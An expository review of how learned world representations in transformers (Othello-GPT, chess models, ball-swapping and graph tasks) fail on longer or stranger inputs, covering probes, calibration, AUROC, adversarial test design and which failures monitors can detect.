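# Silent and detectable failure of learned world representations on larger or stranger inputs

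## What makes a failure silent, and the background needed to recognise one

Neural networks that learn from game records, routes or lists of instructions often build an internal record of the situation those inputs describe, such as which discs are where on a board, which junction a route has reached, or who holds which object. This record, called a *world representation*, consists of activations, the numbers that the network's layers compute while processing an input. Researchers have looked for world representations in networks trained on board games, mazes, graphs, small state-tracking puzzles and street routes. The usual street-route example is TaxiGPT, which was trained on Manhattan taxi rides.

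People train these networks on inputs of limited size and variety, then apply them to other inputs. Inputs from the same source as the training data are *in distribution*, and inputs that differ from it in size, structure or content are *out of distribution*. In a *size shift*, the test inputs are larger than the training inputs. A network may handle out-of-distribution inputs correctly, or it may fail with or without any warning to the person relying on it.

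In one puzzle, five people each hold a ball of a different colour, pairs of them swap balls, and the network must output who holds which colour at the end. For *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?*, Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-layer transformer (the type of network behind current language models) on sequences of 2 to 10 swaps. On new sequences of that length, it placed all five balls correctly every time. With 11 to 19 swaps it did so 28.1% of the time, and with 20 to 40 swaps it never did. Its accuracy on individual balls at 20 to 40 swaps was 20.2%, close to the 20% expected from guessing. A larger, twelve-layer version placed all five correctly 38.1% of the time with 11 to 19 swaps, and also dropped to zero with 20 to 40.

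The network returns five colours in the same format after forty swaps as after four, so a user cannot spot a failure from the format. But the network chooses each colour separately, so nothing forces the five to differ, and a user could check whether two people have ended up with the same ball. Five independent random guesses all differ only about 4% of the time, so this check catches nearly every failure of a network that guesses in this way, but none from a network that always outputs a proper arrangement that is wrong. Both networks would score 20% per ball, so a user cannot tell from accuracy alone which one they have.

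*Length generalization* means staying accurate on sequences longer than any in training. Only some transformers do this, so good results at the training length don't show whether a model will stay accurate on longer sequences. In *PAR*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) modified a small language model to apply its middle layers once per move, and trained the prediction after pass *k* to match the state after *k* moves. Trained on at most 32 moves, the model got the complete state right in 95.5% of sequences of 512 moves, averaged over six training runs. In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025), a transformer that writes out intermediate steps was trained on sequences of up to 20 operations. Its accuracy was 0.99 at length 20, 0.527 at length 23 and zero at length 30.

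### Where a transformer holds the state, and how a probe reads it

A transformer cuts its input into tokens (a word fragment, or in a game one move) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each token position. Every layer reads that vector and adds something to it. In the notation of Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, slightly simplified, one layer does this:

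- x_mid = x + (the sum of the attention heads' outputs)
- x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Attention heads bring in information from earlier positions. The MLP, a small network inside the layer, works on one position at a time. Each layer adds its output to a running total, a vector called the *residual stream*, so what an early layer adds stays available to later ones unless something cancels it. After the last layer, a matrix turns this vector into one score per possible next token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The probability of the chosen answer is one kind of *confidence*. A language model can also output a statement of certainty, in words or as a percentage, which may not match that probability.

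A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts a chosen fact from these vectors. To build one, a researcher runs the network on many inputs, saves the residual stream at some layer, and pairs each saved vector with a fact known independently of the network, such as whether a certain square holds a black disc. The researcher then fits the classifier to those pairs without changing the network. A linear probe only multiplies the vector by a matrix of weights before the softmax. A non-linear probe also has a hidden layer, so it can extract more complicated patterns. However, a strong enough probe could compute the board from traces of the raw moves, and its accuracy would then reflect the probe's own computation. The standard precaution is to fit the same kind of probe to an untrained network and compare the accuracies.

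### Othello-GPT

Much of the evidence on world representations goes back to one small transformer trained on games of Othello. In this board game, a move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A single move can therefore change squares far from the new disc, so working out the board from a list of moves takes nontrivial computation.

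In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million Othello games of random legal play. It was given only the moves, encoded with one token per playable square, and not the board or the rules. On games outside the training set, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. To test whether it had memorised games, they removed from the training data all games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. The error rate rose only to 0.02%.

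They then fitted probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes had error rates of at least 20.4%, not much better than the rate of about 27% on an untrained network. Non-linear probes brought the error down to 1.7%, but stayed above 25% on the untrained network. The trained network therefore encoded the board, apparently in a non-linear form.

Linear probes had done poorly because of how the squares were labelled. When Nanda and colleagues relabelled each square from the viewpoint of the player to move, as "mine", "yours" or "empty", accuracy rose from about 75% to as much as 99.6%. The network predicts moves for both sides, so a disc that is "mine" on one move is "yours" on the next, and the signal available to a linear probe for "black" changes sign each time. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) found similar accuracy in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*,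 rising from 90.8% at the first layer to 99.5% at the last. Probes used as a warning system could mislead in the same way, by making a good representation look poor when they test for the wrong variable.

Even if a probe reads the board accurately, the network may not use that information. Researchers test this by changing the activations so that the probe reads a different board, then checking whether the network's moves fit the new board. Li and colleagues altered one square at a time and compared the network's top moves with the legal moves on the edited board, counting both missing and surplus moves as errors. The average number of errors fell from 2.68 without the edit to 0.12 with it, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on boards that no legal game can reach. Nanda and colleagues got a similar effect (2.72 down to 0.10) just by adding a multiple of the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction to the residual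 stream.

The unreachable boards are a kind of out-of-distribution test. Othello-GPT passes it, which shows that its later layers can turn a strange board into suitable moves. Because the experimenter supplied the boards, the test doesn't show whether the earlier layers can build a correct board from a strange sequence of moves, which is usually the more important question for size shift.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the exercise with seven language models: GPT-2, Bart, T5, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on the full set of random games, each produced an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. Yuan and Søgaard distrusted probes, partly because a probe can pick up accidental correlations, so they learned a linear map between two models' activations on the same games. They report up to 99% accuracy for an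 unsupervised version, in which the algorithm wasn't told which activations belonged together, and closely matching board features across models. This makes it less likely that the board is an artefact of one network or one probe. But alignment between models is evidence about what they encode, and it cannot replace an intervention, which tests whether they use what they encode. When the same models had to produce two moves in a row, their error rates rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%.

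### Encoding the state, using it, and getting the answer right

Whether a network encodes the state, whether it uses what it encodes, and whether its output is right are separate questions. For Othello-GPT in the middle of a game, the answer to all three is yes, but several experiments show why a yes to one does not establish the others.

Chess is the clearest case of a network encoding a state that it hardly seems to use. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 transformers on chess games and had each one play against adversaries that make only legal moves but choose them to provoke an illegal reply. The models trained on the largest datasets made legal moves at least 99.75% of the time in ordinary test games, but the strongest adversary still beat most of them. Another test used an adversary that chose moves to maximise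 the errors of a probe that reads the board from the model's activations. When the models trained on the largest datasets played illegal moves against this adversary, only 2% to 19% of those moves would have been legal on the board the probe read. This interpretation follows the paper's table caption, because the main text defines the ratio the opposite way, which doesn't fit the paper's conclusion.

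Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of their models the decoded board has no causal role in choosing the move. But they read the board from the last layer, where the network has nearly finished computing its move, while Li and colleagues intervened from the middle layers onward. A chess model could use a board in its middle layers and still have an unused copy in the last one. Either way, these models made illegal moves even when the probe read the board accurately.

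A model's output can also be right when its decoded world state looks wrong. Nanda and colleagues found that late in Othello games, the decoded board gets worse while the predicted moves stay legal, and from about move 30 the correct moves often appear in an earlier layer than the correct board. With few empty squares left, the network may have a shortcut that does not need the whole board. It still uses the board to some extent, because editing the board representation in late positions changes the moves as expected. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) found that transformers that reuse their layers in a loop could reach the right final answer on a state-tracking task although their readout did not show all the correct intermediate states. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that language models gather the relevant facts in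 parallel at the last token, once the question is clear, rather than updating a running state as they read. A monitor that checks for an up-to-date state at every token would therefore flag a model that is working normally.

A representation can also encode only part of the state, so it is often too strong to call it "lost". Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, probed models that track the order of three shuffled objects. The six possible orders fall into two groups of three, depending on whether an even or odd number of swaps produces them. At some layers of some models, the probe assigned a probability of about one third to the correct order, as expected if the layer encoded only which group the order belonged to.

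### Silent to which monitor?

A *monitor* is any procedure that checks a model's outputs, confidence or activations and raises an alarm when they indicate that a failure is likely. A *silent failure* is a wrong output for which a named monitor raises no alarm. A *detectable failure* is a wrong output accompanied by a signal that a named monitor can detect without access to the right answer. Both definitions name a monitor because one monitor can miss a wrong answer that another detects. The check for duplicate ball colours was a monitor, and whether it raised an alarm depended on the form of the mistake.

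*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) describes two probes on the hidden states of reasoning models. One gave a certain type of failed solution higher confidence scores than it gave near misses, while a second, combined probe gave the same type lower scores than near misses. Someone relying on the first probe would tend to overlook these failures, which the second makes easier to detect.

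The condition about the right answer rules out many laboratory checks. Researchers who study Othello-GPT can replay each game and see when the decoded board is wrong. A monitor in use has no true board to compare with the decoded one, but it can check for contradictions, such as a move that is illegal on the decoded board, or for activations unlike those seen in training.

What a monitor can detect when the network answers wrongly depends largely on whether the representation is intact and whether confidence falls. The table gives an invented example of each combination. All are wrong answers about one ball after 30 swaps.

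| | Confidence falls | Confidence stays high |
|---|---|---|
| **Representation intact** | A probe reads the correct arrangement; the output puts 35% on a wrong colour | A probe reads the correct arrangement; the output puts 97% on a wrong colour |
| **Representation lost** | A probe reads a wrong arrangement; the output puts close to 20% on every colour | A probe reads a wrong arrangement; the output puts 97% on a wrong colour |

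When confidence falls, a simple rule such as "send anything below 60% to a person" catches the error, whatever state the representation is in.

When the representation is intact and the model is confident, the confidence rule raises no alarm, but a monitor that compares the output with the decoded state can detect a mismatch. The illegal chess moves may belong in this cell of the table, depending on how much probability the models gave them. Most of them conflicted with the decoded board, so a program that knows the rules of chess could have flagged those without knowing which move was best. The strongest adversary steers towards positions where an illegal move has as much probability as possible, which suggests that confident cases exist.

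A lost representation with high confidence is the worst combination, because neither the confidence rule nor comparing the output with the decoded state detects the failure. The network computed the output from that state, so the two may agree perfectly even though both are wrong. The only remaining signs are a decoded state that is impossible in itself or activations that look unusual. Jung and colleagues' transformer at 20 to 40 swaps belongs in the lower row if its internal state has degraded as far as its answers. Chance-level accuracy fits both cells of that row, so only the transformer's output probabilities would show which one applies.

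### Calibration, ECE and AUROC

To tell whether a model stays too confident when it fails, we can check whether it is *calibrated*, meaning that its confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. Of all the answers it gives at 70% confidence, about 70% should be correct. For software agents that work through a task in steps, *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) writes this as c_t ≈ P(Y = 1 | h_t). The confidence at step *t* (c_t) should match the probability that the whole task succeeds (Y = 1), given everything that has happened so far (h_t).

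The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, taken over groups of predictions with similar confidence and weighted by group size. It is zero for a perfectly calibrated model. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 60 are right, a gap of 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. It gives another 100 at 60% confidence and 55 are right, a gap of 0.05. Its ECE is (100 × 0.30 + 100 × 0.05) / 200 = 0.175.

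An average calibration error can hide failures on larger inputs. Suppose a model gives 900 answers on short inputs, all at 90% confidence, and 810 are right, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is zero. Suppose also that the 100 answers from the earlier example, of which 60 were right, were on long inputs. Across all 1,000 answers, 870 are right at 90% confidence and the ECE is 0.03, but on the long inputs alone it is 0.30. A calibration figure is informative about size shift only if it is computed separately for the larger inputs.

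A monitor also needs to rank answers so that the doubtful ones come first. *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well it does this. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.0. Here the positive cases are wrong answers, and lower confidence means a higher score. Suppose two wrong answers have confidences of 0.90 and 0.60, and three right ones have 0.95, 0.80 and 0.70. The wrong answer has the lower confidence in four of the six possible pairs of a wrong and a right answer, so the AUROC is 4/6, or about 0.67.

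A model can score perfectly on one of these measures and badly on the other. A model that gives every answer at 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time has an ECE of zero but an AUROC of 0.5, because its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A model that gives its right answers 99% and its wrong ones 98%, with equal numbers of each, has an AUROC of 1.0 but is overconfident by nearly 0.49. A monitor could work very well with the second model once someone had found the right cut-off, but a user who took its percentages at face value would be misled half the time. Measured differences are rarely this clear. In a question-answering task in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), the confidence agents stated in words was slightly better at ranking than a baseline based on step position, and slightly worse as a probability forecast. Neither difference was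 statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, and in a second task the baseline did better on every metric.

AUROC also allows a direct comparison of two monitors on Othello-GPT. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) inserted illegal moves into game records and tested whether the network's activations revealed them. A linear probe trained on labelled legal and illegal moves reached an AUROC of 0.94. A second monitor, which needed no labelled violations, compared how far the residual stream moved from one turn to the next with the usual distance at that point in legal games. It reached about 0.68. Many violations that the probe ranks correctly therefore have ordinary distances, and would be silent to anyone who relied on distance alone. Both monitors only had to recognise an illegal move already present in the input, which is easier than predicting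 that the network's own next answer will be wrong.

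## Choosing larger and stranger test inputs

To learn whether a model's failures are silent, a tester needs inputs on which the model fails and a reliable record of the right answers. Inputs from the same source as the training data rarely produce enough failures, so the tester also needs larger or stranger ones. An input can become larger or stranger in several ways, and a model that handles one kind of change may still fail on another.

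### Five kinds of change

The simplest change is to add steps. Jung and colleagues kept five people and five colours in every ball-swapping puzzle and varied only the number of swaps, up to 80 in their longest test set.

Adding objects, by contrast, enlarges the state the model has to represent. Five people can hold five balls, one each, in 120 arrangements, and ten people can hold ten balls in 3,628,800. The experiments in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) control the number of possible states separately from the sequence length. Covering the combinations took more than 200,000 training runs.

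A tester can also make a graph denser. A graph consists of nodes joined by edges, its density is the share of possible edges that are present, and a node's degree is its number of edges. The mean degree equals the density times one less than the number of nodes, so the two cannot both stay constant as a graph grows. *GRAIN* (2026) kept density near 0.46 while graphs grew from 10–15 nodes to 31–40, and the mean degree tripled from 5.3 to 16.1. The share of graphs that its model recovered exactly fell from 99.63% to 93.72%. When the same graphs were split into thirds by density instead, the lowest share in any third was 95.07%. *GRAIN* concludes that size was more strongly associated with failure than density, but the larger graphs had about eight times as many edges, and a single wrong edge prevents an exact match.

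*Scaling Graph Reasoning in Language Models with Learnable Graph Positional Encodings* (2026) held the mean degree near 4.3 as graphs grew from 50 nodes to 600. Density therefore fell from about 0.09 to 0.007, while the lists of nodes and edges grew from about 1,500 tokens to 18,400. Testing larger graphs usually means testing longer inputs as well.

A history can also be legal but unlikely without being longer. For example, the same two people in the ball puzzle might swap thirty times in a row, or both players in a chess game might open with random moves. Cao and colleagues also used illegal histories, inserting Othello moves that each broke one rule: a disc on an occupied square, a disc that trapped nothing, or a move out of turn.

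In the last kind of change, an adversary chooses the sequence. The adversary is a program that searches for inputs on which a particular model fails. It can find failures that random sampling would almost never find, but its success rate doesn't estimate how often ordinary users will encounter them.

### Building the test set

The main rule is to vary one thing at a time. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports an experiment that shows how easily a tester can blame the wrong thing. The task was to start from a number and repeatedly multiply by one listed number and add another, giving the result after each step. The 24-step version was the first 24 steps of the 48-step version, so Zhao could score the same steps in both. A language model, Qwen3-8B, attempted 100 problems eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version, but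 in 573 of 800 runs of the long one.

In a follow-up with 100 new problems, where the gap was 9.5 percentage points, Zhao changed the prompt in stages and found that most of the loss came from the longer prompt rather than from the extra steps the model had to do. Adding an instruction to output only the first 24 values gained 3.3 points. Lengthening the lists of numbers from 24 to 48 entries, while still asking for 24 values, lost 11.5 points. Asking for all 48 values lost only another 1.3. On a second model, gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for about half of the gap.

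Every token in the test should also have occurred in training. If the token for a particular square never appeared in training, a maze model cannot have learned where that square is, and its failure is not evidence about its map of the other squares. For this reason, *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024) placed small training mazes inside a 7×7 lattice. A model can still fail when every token is familiar. In *Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction* (2024), a model trained on 20×20 mazes solved none of the 10×10 mazes it was given, even though the squares had the same tokens. It solved all of them when each was placed in the corner of a random 20×20 maze. So it's worth presenting a problem in a format close to the training format before concluding that the model fails because of the problem's size.

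The test set needs an exact simulator, a program that applies the rules and computes the true state after every step. The simulator gives correct answers for sequences of any length and shows where a model makes its first error, which an average can hide. *State Propagation Also Satisfies* (2026) trains models on sequences of length 16, tests them at lengths up to 64 with 1,000 new sequences per length, and uses five training runs for each model. This is a good design except that accuracy is averaged over all positions in a sequence. A model that is right for the first 60 of 64 steps and wrong for the last four would score 94% without ever getting the final state right.

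Finally, the tester should record accuracy, confidence and activations on the same inputs, in the same run, because whether a failure is silent depends on all three for a given answer. If accuracy comes from one set of inputs and confidence from another, the tester can't tell whether the wrong answers were the low-confidence ones. It also helps to save activations from the middle layers as well as the last, as the chess probes below show.

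### Why a high share of legal moves misleads

The chess study by Balogh and Jelasity is the most thorough test of this kind on a board game. They trained 24 models, one for each combination of six datasets and four training objectives. Three datasets held random legal games (500,000, 2 million and 10 million), and three held purposeful games (500,000 high-quality games, 8 million played by the chess engine Stockfish, and 16 million played by people on the website Lichess). They trained models either to predict the next token or to spread probability evenly over all legal options, in each case with and without a board-reading probe trained alongside the model.

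On 10,000 unseen games, the twelve models trained on the three largest datasets made legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time. The other twelve did so 94.65% to 99.14% of the time.

A legal-move rate of 99.75% still means one illegal move in 400. A game in the Stockfish dataset averages 81 moves (counting each player's moves separately), so about 18% of games of that length would contain an illegal move if errors were independent. The bigger problem is that errors may be concentrated in positions that ordinary test games seldom reach. The model with the highest share of legal moves, 99.98%, was trained on Lichess games with the evenly spread objective. When Balogh and Jelasity had it play both sides from 1,000 openings, it broke the rules in 91.6% of the games, either by making an illegal move or by marking the game as over when it wasn't. At a steady error rate of 0.02%, games would have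 to last roughly 12,000 moves for that many to contain an error.

The likely explanation is length. No game in the training data was longer than 150 moves, and many models, especially those with this objective, became extremely unreliable beyond that point. Balogh and Jelasity take this as a sign that the models don't use an abstract board that is independent of sequence length. A less interesting possibility is that their GPT-2 architecture learns a separate vector for each position in the input, and the models never learned useful vectors for positions that no training game reached. In that case, the test broke the rule about unfamiliar tokens, but with unfamiliar positions.

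An average score can also hide an inconsistent representation on inputs of ordinary length. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested whether Othello models predict the same next moves after different openings that lead to the same board. A model trained on real games did well on next-move and probe tests, but its predictions failed to match for most of these pairs. This check is useful to testers because a simulator can generate the pairs with little computation, and a mismatch reveals an error even before anyone works out which prediction is wrong.

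### How the five adversaries pick moves

Each game in the main chess experiment began with one of 1,000 ten-move openings from the model's training data. The adversary then played White and the model played Black, always choosing its most probable option. The adversary won if the model made an illegal move or wrongly ended the game.

After a history *s*, each of the five adversaries picks the legal move *a* with the highest score *f*, where *M* stands for the probability that the model assigns:

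- The illegal-move oracle looks one move ahead. It tries every legal move and finds the most probable illegal reply to each, so *f* is the maximum of *M*(*b* | *s*, *a*) over illegal replies *b*.
- The board-state oracle picks the move after which a probe's reading of the board is most wrong, so *f* is the probe's error.
- Adversarial detours, a method from Vafa and colleagues' work, picks the move that the model rates least probable, so *f* = −*M*(*a* | *s*).
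- The random adversary picks any legal move.
- The own-move adversary picks the legal move that the model rates most probable, so *f* = *M*(*a* | *s*). In effect the model plays both sides while someone corrects White's mistakes.

The table gives the percentage of games each adversary won against two models trained to predict the next token.

| Adversary | Trained on 10 million random games | Trained on Lichess games | Same Lichess model, after 60 random opening moves |
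|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal-move oracle | 97.2 | about 39 | 86.4 |
| Board-state oracle | 54.1 | about 6 | 24.5 |
| Adversarial detours | 51.6 | about 7 | 37.4 |
| Random | 67.3 | 10.7 | 49.5 |
| Own-move | 17.2 | 28.7 | 35.1 |

For most of the 24 models, at least one adversary won nearly every game. The illegal-move oracle won between 97.2% and 100% of games against the twelve models trained on random games, but adversaries that picked improbable moves, or moves that confused the probe, often did no better than random play. The oracle was stronger than the adversaries that run the model once per move, but it took 10 to 20 times as much computing time.

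When the Lichess model played both sides uncorrected, it broke the rules in 42.7% of games, slightly more often than against the strongest adversary, so it is not the exception it appears to be. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that models trained on purposeful play look sound because their moves steer games back towards familiar positions, so they started new games from random legal openings. The illegal-move oracle's success rose to 66.7% after 20 random moves, 78.5% after 40 and 86.4% after 60.

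That supports their suspicion, but those openings were both longer and stranger than the ten-move openings from real games. Starting some games after 60 moves of ordinary human play would show how much of the rise comes from length.

Games counted as "won" include two kinds of failure. Against the model trained on 10 million random games, the illegal-move oracle forced an illegal move in 44.5% of games and a false ending in 50.2%. A program that knows the rules would catch either, but a false ending is a much narrower mistake than losing track of the pieces. For some other models, the two rates add up to far less than the total success rate, possibly because the breakdown omits failures after move 150.

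### Wrong board or wrong rule?

An illegal move can come from a wrong representation of the board or from misapplying a rule to a correct one, and the two causes leave different signs for a monitor. Balogh and Jelasity sorted the errors by type. If a model outputs a move for a piece that isn't there or that belongs to its opponent, its representation of the board is probably wrong. But the most common errors included moving a piece that was blocked or had to stay where it was, and those could have either cause.

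Their probe results suggest that the illegal moves did not come from a wrong board, at least at the layer they examined. The probes read the last layer and classified each of the 64 squares as empty or as one of twelve kinds of piece. Probes fitted afterwards to the models from the three largest datasets got 94% to 97% of squares right. Those figures are inflated because many squares are empty and easy to guess. On squares where a piece stood, or where the probe placed one, accuracy was only 84% to 93%. Probes trained alongside the models were right on at least 99.99% of squares, but making the board this readable barely changed how often the models broke the rules.

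Balogh and Jelasity also compared the direction in which a small change to the activations would most improve the board reading with the direction that would most improve the move prediction. The two were almost perpendicular in every model. The board-state oracle sharply increased the probe's errors but won relatively few games, which fits the same pattern. This evidence covers only the last layer, so someone with activations from every layer could still test whether the chess models use a board representation in earlier layers.

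Giving the model the board can also separate the two causes. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a 270-million-parameter model to choose a move from a written description of the position, without move history. They removed from training every position in which a side had more pieces of one type than it starts with, or two bishops on the same colour of square. The model chose legal moves in 100% of ordinary test positions, 97.2% of those with extra pieces and 97.6% of those with the unusual bishops. On invented boards with up to 15 knights, it chose legal moves 90.2% of the time.

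So the model still followed the rules fairly well when it didn't have to work out the board itself. This suggests that tracking the board is a large part of the difficulty, though the results are only loosely comparable because the study used a larger model than Balogh and Jelasity's and no adversary. Move quality fell more. The model matched Stockfish's first choice in 56.3% of ordinary test positions, 30.5% of those with extra pieces and 2.0% of those with many knights. Part of the difference arises because some positions have more good moves than others. A monitor that checks only legality would miss almost all of the weak moves.

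### How small errors compound

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent and never corrected. The probability that all *n* steps are right is then *pⁿ*. At 99.9% accuracy per step, the model gets 100 steps all right about 90% of the time, but 1,000 steps only about 37% of the time. A small difference in per-step accuracy that hardly shows in a short test can also have a large effect on the result of a long one. At 99.8%, for example, the figure for 1,000 steps drops to about 14%.

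Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to show that the success rate falls to *s* after about ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps, where *p* is the accuracy per step. A model therefore has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without a mistake at 99% accuracy, and about 693 at 99.9%. They count a step as correct if the model updates the previous state correctly, even if that state was already wrong. Otherwise, one early mistake in a running total would make every later step count as wrong too.

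The formula is most useful as a baseline, which is how *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) recommends using it. A tester measures *p* on short inputs, calculates *pⁿ*, and looks for an explanation if the result on long inputs differs from *pⁿ*.

One reason for a worse result is that earlier mistakes can cause later ones. Sinha and colleagues gave language models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. They replaced the models' earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors. The larger that share, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, and this affected larger models too. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not lose accuracy, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Zhao's experiment contradicts another assumption, that *p* is the same in short and long tasks, because the same 24 steps went wrong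 more often inside the longer task.

Clustered errors can have the opposite effect, because the same average accuracy then leaves more runs without any errors. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied recorded runs of AI agents on software-engineering and computer-use tasks. They found that a step was roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong. Hard tasks may account for part of this, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out about observational results of this kind. Suppose a model is 99.9% accurate on average but its errors come in bursts of ten. A burst then starts about once in 10,000 steps, and about 90% of 1,000-step runs contain no errors, compared with 37% if the errors were independent.

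Lenient scoring can have a similar effect. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), the model GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of single tasks on average. At that rate, it would be expected to pass about 35% of chains of twenty tasks, but it passed 72.7%. One plausible reason is that the chains were scored only on the final answer and the earlier results that later steps needed, so some mistakes along the way did not affect the score.

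Even a good fit to *pⁿ* doesn't show that errors are independent. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) found that, for ten models working through chains of twenty coding requests, a constant error rate predicted the share of flawless chains to within 0.6 to 2.9 percentage points. But when two models both failed on a chain, their first failures fell on the same request 44.6% of the time, compared with the 5.4% expected if the positions were independent. Some requests were evidently hard for many models. Running each long input several times helps reveal hard steps, because they will repeatedly cause failures at the same place.

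## How longer inputs break a tracked state, and what sign each break leaves

Testing shows the input length at which a model starts to fail. Whether a monitor detects the failure depends on what went wrong inside the model, because different faults leave different traces. For example, a fault in the attention heads leaves different traces from a shortcut that tracks only part of the state. A model can have more than one fault.

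### Attention that spreads too thinly

An attention head gives each position a score, converts the scores to weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of vectors computed from those positions. The conversion uses the softmax function, which makes each weight proportional to *e* raised to the power of the score. Suppose only one of *n* items is relevant, such as the last swap that moved a certain ball. The other items all have the same score, and the relevant item's score is higher by a fixed gap *g*. Its weight is then

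*w* = *eᵍ* / (*eᵍ* + *n* − 1)

With a gap of 5, *eᵍ* is about 148. Among 16 items, the relevant one gets 148/163, or 0.91, of the attention. Among 1,024 items, it gets 148/1,171, or 0.13. The relevant item still gets the most weight, but most of the head's output now comes from the other 1,023. To keep the weight at 0.91 among 1,024 items, the gap would have to grow to about 9.2 and keep growing with the logarithm of the length. In a trained model, the fixed weights and finite vocabulary limit how large the gap can get.

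Li, Boduljak and Zhou (2025), in *On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization*, examined how this dilution affects a head's output. They proved that if the tokens are drawn independently from a finite vocabulary and the vectors being averaged have a mean of zero, the output varies less and less between inputs as they get longer. Roughly, the scores stay within a fixed range, so no single weight can exceed some constant divided by *n*. No item then contributes much to the average, and such averages differ little between inputs. If the weights are equal, the standard deviation of the output falls as 1/√*n*, so making the input four times as long halves it.

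They also measured the effect in Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, because words in real text are not independent. They tracked one component of the first layer's attention output over 100 sequences at each length. Its standard deviation fell roughly as 1/√*n* on random tokens with position information removed, and it also fell clearly on ordinary sentences.

To see whether this harms accuracy, they trained one-layer models on sequences of up to 16 items and tested them on up to 16,384. One task was to find the item with the largest value, and the other was to look up an entry in a dictionary. The order of the items made no difference in either task, which ruled out unfamiliar positions as the cause. As a remedy, they applied layer normalization, which subtracts the mean of a vector's components, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift, to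 the attention output. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over 100 training runs.

| Sequence length | 16 | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest item | 99.6 | 93.7 | 78.0 | 44.2 | 20.8 |
| Largest item, with normalization | 99.6 | 94.8 | 81.0 | 49.2 | 22.6 |
| Dictionary lookup | 99.3 | 89.5 | 67.6 | 38.7 | 17.8 |
| Dictionary lookup, with normalization | 99.4 | 90.7 | 71.7 | 44.1 | 22.4 |

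Normalization helped consistently but only by a few points. Adding a method that adjusts the sharpness of attention at test time raised accuracy at the longest length to 30.4% and 27.7%, which is still poor.

A monitor could look for dilution without knowing the right answer. In a head that normally puts most of its weight on one item, dilution lowers the largest weight. The components of the head's output vector also move closer together, so their variance drops below its usual range, and their mean drifts. The monitor should read the vector before any normalization. In the normalized models, the mean and variance stayed much closer to their training values, but normalization fixed little of the failure, and accuracy at 16,384 items was only about 22%.

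These signs also appear on long inputs that the model answers correctly. A monitor would do just as well by counting tokens, unless low variance distinguishes wrong answers from correct ones among inputs of equal length.

### Outputs that stop where the training outputs stopped

Some failures on long inputs are easy to see. Zavoral, Variš and Bojar (2024), in *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability*, trained very small transformers to copy, reverse or flip strings of the letters *a* and *b* (flipping means writing *b* for each *a* and *a* for each *b*). In one set-up, all training strings had 31 to 40 letters. The models were nearly perfect in that range, but their error rate climbed quickly toward 100% as soon as strings exceeded 40 letters.

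In most of the wrong answers on copying and flipping, the output was correct but ended too early. The model had never produced a letter at position 41, but that can't fully explain the error, because a similar one appeared in a second version of the tasks. In that version, the result was followed by a *c* and then by enough *d*s to reach 70 symbols. These models had practised on all 70 positions, yet they still wrote the *c* too early. They had evidently learned roughly where a result ends as well as how to copy one.

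A program can detect this failure by comparing the lengths of the input and the answer, since a copied or flipped string should be as long as the original. The same check catches overlong answers, which models trained on all three tasks at once often gave to short strings. These answers began correctly and then added extra letters, usually repeats of the last correct one. If a model outputs one state per move, a program could also count the states. Neither check helps with the ball puzzle, because every answer there has five colours.

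Reversal failed differently, because on longer strings even the beginning of the answer was wrong. The first letter of a reversed string is the last letter of the original, so the model has to find the end of an unfamiliarly long string before it can write anything. The length check still catches an output that is too short, but the partial answer is useless. This result comes from one-layer models, and earlier theoretical work suggests that reversal needs at least two layers, so deeper models may do better.

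Zavoral and colleagues suggest blocking the end-of-output symbol to find out whether the models could continue correctly, but they did not test this. Using it as a repair would be risky, because a model that could not continue correctly would then give a wrong answer of the right length, which is harder to detect than an answer that is too short.

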